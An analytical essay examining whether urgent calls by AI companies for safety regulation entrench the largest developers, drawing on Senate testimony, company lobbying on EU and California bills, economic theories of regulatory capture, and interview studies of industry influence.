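# Whether Urgent Calls for AI Safety Rules Entrench the Largest AI Developers

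## The charge, the people who make it and the terms it uses

Since 2023 the heads of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have asked governments to regulate those systems, often adding that little time remains. Critics reply that such rules would shield the same companies from competition. A large firm can pay for lawyers, tests and audits that a small one cannot afford, so a rule adopted in the name of safety could leave the market to fewer and larger firms. Scholars, programmers, investors and government officials have all made this charge, but they want conflicting remedies.

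People in the dispute use several of its terms loosely. Here, a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. An incumbent is a frontier developer that already holds a large share of revenue, computing power or political access, and a challenger is a firm or open project that competes with incumbents or might enter their market. Entrenchment is a lasting gain in an incumbent's position over challengers, compared with what would have happened without the measure. If a company grows after a law passes but would have grown as much anyway, the law did not entrench it. An urgency argument is a claim that a danger or rival is advancing so fast that governments must shorten or skip their normal deliberation. Safety-based urgency is the version that calls for restraining AI quickly because of the harm it could do.

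### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry. VentureBeat reported that Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them".

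When a senator asked Altman for specific rules, he proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Licensing, in this dispute, means a rule that forbids an activity such as training or releasing a model without prior government permission. Altman also proposed safety standards with tests that a model must pass before deployment, for example whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild. Finally, he wanted outside experts to audit compliance, so that neither the company nor the agency would be the only judge.

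Altman also told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to limit the duty would be by the amount of computing power that goes into a model, with a figure that could change as algorithms became more efficient. This is a size threshold, a level of computing power, spending or revenue below which a duty does not apply. He preferred a line based on capability, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the line would work under a different framework. He said regulatory pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead.

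The charge came up at the same hearing. Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, and Altman said it might slow American industry while China advanced, or impose burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve an industry's interests rather than the public's. He described rules that resemble greenwashing, change little about safety, and keep out small players because only big ones can handle the paperwork. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, also warned that rules can help big firms get bigger. Altman had given them some reason to worry when, asked about concentration, he predicted that only a relatively few providers would build leading-edge models. He saw a benefit in having fewer companies to watch, though he added that consumers needed enough of them to have a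 choice.

The hearing is a poor example of an urgency argument, though, because Altman asked for a licensing agency without claiming that time was short. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences not for the models of 2023 but for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system as capable as people across most tasks, which he said might take a long time to arrive. Most of the urgency came from the senators, several of whom regretted having acted too late on social media. Montgomery did appeal to urgency, but to oppose the new agency. She said existing regulators could act on present risks at once and Congress should not slow them down.

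Critics responded within days. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that the leading companies could use licensing to slow competitors who lacked the money and legal staff to comply. Emad Mostaque, then head of the startup Stability AI, told The Verge that regulation favours incumbents. The economist Joshua Gans called a licence about as classic a restriction on entry as one can get, and noted that antitrust law offers no remedy when the government itself imposes the restriction. He added that a successful startup would have to choose between going through the licensing process and selling itself to a licence holder, so the rule could remove challengers even if no applicant were refused. By July Microsoft had also backed the idea, proposing that a new agency license "highly capable" foundation models, Axios (2023) reported, while smaller companies and researchers feared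 that the regime would shut them out.

### The charge returns in 2026

Three years later, in June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the argument from speed explicit in an essay that contrasted AI's "lightning pace" with the slowness of legislation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he judged existing transparency laws insufficient. He called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Axios described these proposals as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

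In September Amodei followed with "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in favour of pacing, which means slowing frontier development, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably. But the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the proposals "all benefit Anthropic", since the government would make the whole industry do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He especially doubted the value of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, unless a government backs them.

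Karpf's version of the charge is harder to dismiss as an insult because he believes that Amodei is sincere. But it differs from the charge Riedl and Gans made. If Anthropic has already paid for practices that OpenAI and Google would now have to adopt, Anthropic gains an advantage over other incumbents. Karpf's point about existing practices does not establish whether challengers would lose too, because that depends on which companies the rule covers.

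### Three groups of critics

Scholars of AI ethics were among the earliest to object, and they objected to corporate power more than to regulation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Three days later the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023) published a reply by the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from exploited workers, data taken without permission, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and hold them responsible for their products' outputs.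 They disagreed with the letter's signatories about what was urgent, but they did not want lawmakers to move more slowly, and wrote that "It is indeed time to act".

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, took a similar view of Altman's testimony. It quotes its managing director, Sarah Myers West, who expected licensing to become a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies hold a licence but face no real liability when systems go wrong. She said that talk of AGI pushes accountability into the future. She also criticised executives for encouraging the belief that Congress cannot understand AI, which she said shifts responsibility from the public's representatives to the industry. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Context in June 2023 that meaningful regulation would come from the demands of the people most at risk of harm.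 One academic reply to Altman, in The Conversation, suggested that the government license auditors instead of AI companies, partly because the industry might influence a new agency.

Advocates of open-source software more specifically fear the loss of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote it in response to a white paper on frontier regulation, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore, he argued, keep the public away from the models themselves and allow access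 only through a controlled service. People inside the companies would keep full access and could use it to build the next model faster than anyone outside. A licence would add a further barrier, because a newcomer would need permission before trying to match the state of the art, and control of the board that grants permission would become worth seeking.

Howard would regulate uses instead, with disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he warned against rushing. His argument assumes that developing a model harms nobody until someone uses it. A reader who doubts that assumption, because thieves can copy a model or because testing after release comes too late, may accept everything he says about concentration and still want controls on development.

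Others joined the criticism that autumn. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was releasing its own models openly, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to capture regulation of the industry. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition, which is the closest any statement of 2023 came to blaming haste itself.

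Investors and officials who make the charge mostly want fewer rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that some executives who warned about AI stood to profit from a government-protected cartel. Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark told an audience that Silicon Valley owed its success to its distance from Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Sacks also favoured preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the most careful version of the argument. It says that safety advocates may be entirely sincere, and that incumbents can still use the concern they raise to obtain rules that increase rivals'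 costs. It recommends private governance, through insurers and voluntary standards bodies, instead of new public rules.

The word "capture" therefore covers opposite complaints. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, held that present regulation is what really scares the companies, as AI Now Institute reports, whereas R Street expects incumbents to seek regulation out. Both could be right about different measures. A company may dread liability for harms it causes now and welcome a licence for models it has yet to build. But the two complaints can't be added together as evidence against safety rules in general, because AI Now's is a case for stricter rules and R Street's is a case for hardly any. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued in November 2023 that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that some challengers were themselves asking the government to step in.

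### The market in late 2026

The charge depends on incumbents having a position to protect. In mid-September 2026 Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the AI race and beating OpenAI at its own game. The company had managed two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion, the revenue it might conceivably compete for.

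No company has held a secure lead. Writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, R Street cites research finding that leadership at the frontier alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. It also reports that the price of generative models, adjusted for quality, had fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. R Street argues that firms under such competitive pressure have reason to seek protection from the state. These figures are weak evidence of what licensing would do, because Congress never created the agency that Altman asked for. They show how the market developed without it, which is the baseline for judging a new measure.

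### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the charge has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Urgency shortens deliberation.
2. Shortened deliberation gives incumbents more say.
3. The resulting measures burden challengers more than incumbents.
4. This outweighs what the measures cost incumbents.

Conclusion: the urgency argument entrenches incumbents.

Most critics argue only for premise 3. Riedl's worry about legal costs and Gans's about entry would apply just as well to a licence that Congress adopted after ten years of hearings. If premises 1 and 2 are false, licensing might still entrench incumbents, but urgency would not be the cause. Myers West offers some support for premise 2, although the cause she identifies is lawmakers' belief that AI is too hard for them, which a longer timetable might or might not change.

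Premise 3 depends on who must comply. Altman's 2023 proposal would have spared small firms, at least on paper, and a rule with a well-chosen threshold could burden only the leading companies. Critics rarely defend premise 4, but a power to block the release of the most capable models, like the one Amodei requested, would first affect the companies that build them. Because entrenchment means a lasting gain, a temporary measure entrenches incumbents only if it leaves them with some advantage after it ends.

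Race-based urgency, by contrast, is an argument for building AI quickly and against restraint because a rival, usually China, may get ahead. Altman himself had moved towards this argument by May 2025, when he testified to senators. Fortune (2025) reports that he told them American AI must not be "slowed down", and Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that he said prior government approval of models would be "disastrous".

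## What counts as entrenchment, and what motive can show

The Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) called Anthropic the chief advocate of heavy regulation and accused it of wanting rules to protect its incumbent position. That may or may not be an accurate account of what Anthropic wants, but it doesn't establish that the rules would have that result. Accusations of this kind tend to run together four claims:

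- A company wants a rule.
- The company shaped the rule.
- The rule costs challengers more than it costs the company.
- The rule leaves the company stronger against challengers than it would otherwise have been.

A rule entrenches a company only if it favours that company over newcomers. Public statements and lobbying records can establish that a company wants a rule. To show that the company shaped one, a critic needs drafts, amendments or minutes that trace a provision back to the company. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* offers some evidence of this kind. It reports that the British and American AI safety institutes worked with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic on many of their standards for testing models. But Anthropic's help with a standard does not show whether the standard favours Anthropic over a newcomer.

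Unequal costs can arise even if no company asked for the rule. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the American requirement that new drugs be safe and effective. The requirement may well benefit patients, but large firms can bear the expense far better than small innovators. Peltzman makes the same point about the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit.

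A rule can also cost small companies proportionally more than large ones without entrenching the large ones. Suppose a testing rule delays a leading company's most profitable model by six months and requires a startup to hire two more lawyers. The rule might cost the startup more relative to its revenue, and the startup might still gain ground on the leading company.

### How one would measure it

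Entrenchment would show up in four measures. The first is entry, the number of new firms that begin to train competitive models compared with the number that quit or sell to an incumbent. The second is market share, a company's portion of revenue or usage. The third is the capability gap, the time a challenger needs to match the leader's best model. The fourth is price adjusted for quality, because an unchanged price for a much better model is in effect a price cut.

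None of these means much without an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Suppose the three largest developers hold 70 per cent of revenue when a rule takes effect and 80 per cent two years later. If the cost of chips alone would have raised their share to 79 per cent, the rule accounts for one point of the rise. If their share would otherwise have fallen to 65 per cent, the rule accounts for fifteen points. R Street's figures on the changing lead and falling prices offer a rough starting trend. If either development stopped after a rule took effect, the rule could be the cause, but so could a chip shortage or a merger.

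A better method would compare developers just above a size threshold with those just below it, but so few companies train frontier models that the comparison might rest on two or three firms. Comparing places with and without a law is also difficult, because a company that changes its testing to satisfy one state will probably release the same model everywhere.

The four quantities can also give conflicting evidence of entrenchment. An expensive rule could drive out small developers and widen the capability gap while prices kept falling, because the remaining leaders still competed hard with one another. Customers might not notice for years that challengers had fallen behind.

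### Three theories of why companies welcome rules

Economists were explaining why firms might want regulation long before anyone proposed to license AI. In the most influential account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation from the state and that it works mainly for their benefit. He listed four favours that industries seek: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hamper substitutes or encourage complementary products, and price-fixing. Because subsidies attract newcomers who share the money, he expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

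Applied to AI, the theory predicts that powerful incumbents will prefer a licence to a grant, and that rules will often slow the growth of new firms. It also predicts that incumbents will oppose substitutes, as in Stigler's example of butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine. For a company that sells access to a closed model, the nearest equivalent to margarine is an open-weight model.

Stigler thought that small firms had more influence over political decisions than over markets, so he did not expect the largest firms to get everything they wanted. When the US government allotted oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Exemptions for small AI developers therefore don't refute Stigler's theory. But the theory is hard to test if it can explain favours to either large or small firms,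 and Stigler claimed that it could also explain the exceptional rules that plainly hurt an industry.

Stigler's statistical evidence has a related weakness. He found that in the early 1930s American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were short, and inferred that the railways were protecting the routes on which trucks competed with them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that states with long rail journeys may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. They add that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one, and that companies have often fought costly rules and lost. The United States also deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of his article, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats regulation as a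 barrier that industries want.

While working in government in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules. He expected to teach regulators about costs, but found that industry representatives did not always oppose expensive rules and sometimes feared losing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the example of two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists want less drinking, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want a day without legal competition. The Baptists make the moral case in public, and both groups get the law they want.

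If the idea holds for AI, the rules most likely to pass and last will have support from both safety campaigners and at least some large developers. Yandle applied the idea to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, where he put Altman in both roles. He wrote that Altman's appeal to safety "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but that a sheltered market could also give OpenAI a first-mover advantage while it helped set standards for everyone else. He worried especially about companies, officials and advocates meeting continually, because companies could learn what their competitors were developing.

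However, the comparison with AI is imperfect. A Sunday closing law shut the bars but put no new limits on bootleggers, whereas a licence for frontier models would bind the companies that asked for it. Those companies would gain over their rivals only if the rivals lost more. The analogy also doesn't show whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

The third theory deals with a company that must obey the rule it wants. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) analyzed when a firm profits from making its competitors' production more expensive, even at some cost to itself. They contrasted this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to ruin a rival, for uncertain profits later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business. They gave the example of a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals at almost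 no cost to the dominant firm.

Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a "fringe" of small firms, each of which produces until the cost of one more unit equals that price. A measure that raises the fringe's costs makes it produce less, so the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. When the measure does not affect demand, a sufficient condition is

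$$\frac{\Delta AC_D}{\Delta MC_F} < \frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_s}}$$

Here $\Delta AC_D$ is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and $\Delta MC_F$ is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). $\sigma$ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_s$ measure how strongly demand and the fringe's supply respond to price.

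In an invented example, the dominant firm holds 60 per cent of the market, with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 2. It profits if its own average cost rises by less than 44 per cent of the increase in its rivals' marginal cost. If demand is three times as elastic, the limit drops to 21 per cent, because more customers leave when the price rises. An AI incumbent should therefore gain most from a rule when buyers have no alternative. If they could switch to a foreign or open-weight model outside the rule, the incumbent would gain less and have a reason to want those models covered too.

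The formula fits AI only loosely, for two reasons. First, several companies compete at the frontier, so any one that raised its price could lose customers to the others. Second, much of the cost of safety testing is fixed, because a developer tests a model before release and does not pay again for every query. Fixed costs do not change the cost of one more unit. They harm challengers mainly by making some leave the market and deterring others from entering it, an effect Salop and Scheffman also describe. A critic who wants evidence that testing rules entrench incumbents should therefore look first at entry.

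Salop and Scheffman also treated harm to rivals and harm to consumers as separate conditions. If a measure makes buyers value the product more, consumers may be better off even at a higher price. A safety rule that gave hospitals or banks good reason to trust AI might benefit them in this way and still drive out small developers.

### What self-interest is evidence of

The best argument from motive is that managers understand their own costs, and often their rivals', much better than legislators do, and they answer to investors. If a company uses money and political favours to obtain a rule, it probably expects to do better with the rule than without it. An outsider who can't estimate the rule's effects directly has good reason to treat the company's support as a clue to them.

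Political theory strengthens the inference. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, reasons that badly designed technology laws benefit a few companies and spread the costs thinly across the public, who have little incentive to organise. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rely mostly on general fraud, contract and liability law instead. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes politics as a battle between interest groups and treats AI developers as a new group whose standing rises as their industry grows. If both are right, the companies with the most to gain from a rule are also becoming better able to get it.

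This is a good reason for suspicion, but it supports a narrower conclusion than critics usually draw. A company compares a rule with what it expects to happen without it. If it fears a harsher bill next year, it may support a mild one now, even one that costs it money and doesn't affect its rivals. It may also hope to prevent an accident that would discredit the whole industry. Or it may gain at the expense of other incumbents, as Karpf suggested of Anthropic. In each case the company acts in its own interest without necessarily harming challengers.

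A danger can also be real even when a company profits from rules against it. A drug company with a large testing department benefits from strict drug approval, and some untested drugs still poison people. If an executive would support a profitable rule whether or not she believed in the danger, her support is almost no evidence about the danger. Her profit doesn't show that the danger is imaginary either. Evidence about the danger has to come from tests, incidents and experts with less at stake.

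A pattern of favour towards large firms also does not prove that they captured the regulator. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled product approval as a series of decisions by an official who learns as evidence arrives, faces varying political pressure, and must choose when to stop waiting and approve. As its title indicates, the paper argues that larger firms can receive protection even from an agency that producers have not captured. With AI, an official who has examined five models from one developer might need less new evidence about the sixth, so a newcomer would wait longer even if nobody had lobbied for the delay.

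Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later proposed a stricter definition of capture. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, regulation is captured when it repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and does so through "the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter and Moss noted that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to show the cause. They also concluded that the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators no longer has compelling evidence behind it.

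Motive matters on this definition of capture, because an industry that benefits by accident doesn't count as having captured its regulator. Entrenchment depends on how a rule affects challengers, whatever the motive behind it. A rule could entrench incumbents even if the people who wrote it dislike them, and an incumbent could write a rule in its own interest that fails to protect it. So a critic who proves bad faith still has to show the effect on challengers, and a company can't answer the charge of entrenchment just by proving good faith.

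The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the purposes Congress has written into statutes and asking whether industry has steered policy away from them, weakly or strongly. This test works for an agency with an old and clear mandate, but it helps less with AI, where companies are lobbying over the content of the statutes themselves.

Anyone who distrusts companies lobbying for regulation should distrust companies lobbying against it just as much. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument on the grounds that officials who warn of capture may be serving the companies opposed to regulation. Opposing a bill also doesn't show that a company would lose ground under it, because the company may dislike the expense but suffer less from it than its smaller rivals.

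### What the companies did when there was a bill

If incumbents wanted regulation as a barrier to entry, they should have supported it when legislators were considering specific bills. They mostly did not, although Anthropic's record differs from OpenAI's.

The European Union's AI Act was the first major case. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials to weaken the Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In a paper sent to officials in 2022, OpenAI had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, a classification that would have brought much stricter duties. This counts against the view that OpenAI wanted heavy rules to keep others out, because the high-risk classification would also have burdened anyone else who built a general-purpose model. The lobbying could still have hurt small firms, since duties that attach to uses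 of a model rather than the model itself fall on the companies that build products with it. Many of those companies are small, though they are more often OpenAI's customers than its competitors.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, divided the incumbents. OpenAI opposed it that August and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also objected, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic criticised the early text and asked for amendments. After legislators adopted many of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

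The amendments Anthropic requested are more informative than its final position. It asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to enforce the law before any harm occurred. Stigler's theory predicts that an industry would want such an agency, because a body with authority over developers might one day control entry. Anthropic clearly influenced the text, and it used that influence to lighten the bill for every developer covered. By June 2026, when Amodei asked for government power to block releases, the company's position had moved much closer to what Stigler's theory predicts.

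In 2025 California tried again with SB 53, a narrower bill concerned mainly with transparency. Anthropic endorsed it in early September. OpenAI did not, and in August it had asked Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant if they already followed comparable federal or European arrangements. Newsom signed the bill at the end of September. Anthropic already published much of what the law would require, so it could endorse the bill without having to change much, which is evidence for Karpf's suspicion. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted to exclude challengers, because the law's main duties apply only to large developers.

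The argument over Anthropic's motives became public two weeks later. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads the company's policy work, published an essay explaining why he was both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks made his accusation of fear-mongering in response, on X, where he also said Anthropic was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Clark replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company wanted a federal standard. Amodei then said in a statement that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies.

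Sacks made one claim about motive and another about effect, and a short post could hardly establish either. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 itself damages startups. Amodei's point about customers is weaker than it looks, because most startups that buy Claude do not train frontier models. Anthropic could want thousands of them to flourish and still prefer that none became a rival developer. Sacks later said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, countered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive while its small firms disappear.

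In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. This is compatible with Altman's rejection of prior approval in May 2025 if the rules require testing and disclosure but not prior approval. A national rule could also spare OpenAI from having to follow differing state laws. Like Altman's 2023 testimony, a general call for rules commits a company to little until a bill specifies the duties, the penalties and the firms covered. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and its letter on SB 53 are better evidence of what it would accept, though both predate the events of 2026 and its view may have changed.

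Spending doesn't fit the simple picture either. OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, Anthropic about $0.7 million, and Meta roughly $24 million. Those totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, from chips to copyright, so they don't show how much went on safety rules. Campaign money is easier to assign to a side. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, which campaigns for a single light federal framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

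## Whether haste itself favours large developers

A critic who blames urgency, and not just the content of a rule, has to show that calls for speed shorten deliberation and that a short process gives incumbents more say than a long one.

### The case for speed

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains the fullest recent argument for hurrying. He compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and he argues that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He worries that even the steps policymakers were taking by mid-2026 came at least a year late.

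Amodei did not always want to hurry. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary safety policy. When requirements are fixed, he says, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping to collect the evidence for more precise rules. He thinks that evidence has now arrived, chiefly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

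But his old reason for waiting still applies to part of his proposal. He says the risks are "clearly here", but also that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. The testing he wants would cover all of them. He can point to an existing model for cyberattacks, but for the other risks legislators would still have to write requirements for dangers they can only partly foresee.

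OpenAI made a similar appeal on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned, and preferred "meaningful action over policy perfection". He argued that dangerous capabilities will spread beyond a few laboratories because other developers, including makers of open models, will approach today's frontier. Until Congress acts, he wants states to pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

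Lehane also answered the charge of entrenchment. He would apply the requirements to a handful of well-funded laboratories and leave out startups and researchers far from the frontier. He added that those laboratories now largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks, so public standards would take some power away from them. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that nobody sets the rules when there is no law. His account of OpenAI's record is too generous, though. He lists California's SB 53 among the laws the company has supported, but OpenAI did not endorse it while legislators were considering it.

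Whether such appeals shorten deliberation depends on who hears them. More than three years after Altman's testimony, Congress had not created the agency he asked for. The executive branch can move much faster. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Urgency seems more likely to shift decisions to officials who can act without Congress than to make Congress act faster.

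### What experts say about industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

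| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding and access to computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Draw on officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
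| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the making of rules | 1 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees feared that industry would succeed in getting weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One thought that developers had not yet commercialised their products well enough to care about regulatory barriers. The other said that such barriers do not matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason is weaker now that Anthropic has had profitable quarters.

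The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how much it changed any law. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they warn against concluding that industry has already captured US policy. Most of the interviewees did not believe it had. The evidence supports the claim that companies have a lot of influence, but because the study did not compare fast rules with slow ones, it cannot show that haste gives them more.

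In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they class as capture. The articles concerned the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025, according to the AI Accountability Lab's summary of the paper. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. Birhane and colleagues likewise do not claim to measure how often capture happens or what causes it. Still, if large developers had relied mainly on safety-based urgency to get their way in those years, one would expect it to be among the most common justifications.

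The philosopher Thomas Metcalf makes the most direct argument that safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he sees enormous potential for capture because the subject is technically complex, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold much of the power. He notes that in surveys, 62 to 79 per cent of people support regulating AI, and argues that how governments make the rules matters as much as what the rules are for.

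A two-year inquiry would not change the high stakes or the concentrated power, but it could make the complexity easier to handle, because officials would have time to learn the subject or hire people who know it.

### How a short timetable could help incumbents

Congress has little technical expertise of its own. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap, and that many people who understand AI well already work for those companies. Officials cannot easily check claims about a model that only its developer can run. In *Keeping America out in front on AI*, OpenAI described Altman briefing federal policymakers on its new models and called for a national framework "built for safety and speed".

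Regulatory capture does not require corruption. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists unequal expertise, agenda-setting and the movement of staff between government and industry as ordinary routes to it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. An agency with a few months could pay for independent tests or question a rival's engineers, but an agency with only a few days has to rely on the company's briefing. Extra time helps only if officials can get the information, however. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and a longer inquiry would not have changed that without the power to demand the details.

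Legislators in a hurry also need a draft to work from, and the companies already have proposals. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing alongside Amodei's essay and said it would back its proposals with substantial money. OpenAI published a blueprint for governing frontier AI. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offered broader policy ideas and received more than 400 responses. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a formal proposal may be the most important, because it determines what the draft law looks like. Other groups can write early drafts too. Birhane and colleagues note that a US coalition that included labour and consumer organisations published a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the White House's plan.

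The most revealing case is a bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers in 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that the leaked draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting and let companies pay their own evaluators. It also made blocking a dangerous model so hard that critics doubted the government would ever use the power. The draft went beyond what Anthropic had advocated in public, and after the leak the company promised to rewrite parts of it. Outside scrutiny evidently prompted that promise, and a bill that passed within days might have avoided such scrutiny. However, the episode is poor evidence of entrenchment, because the lenient terms would also have benefited any challenger that the bill covered.

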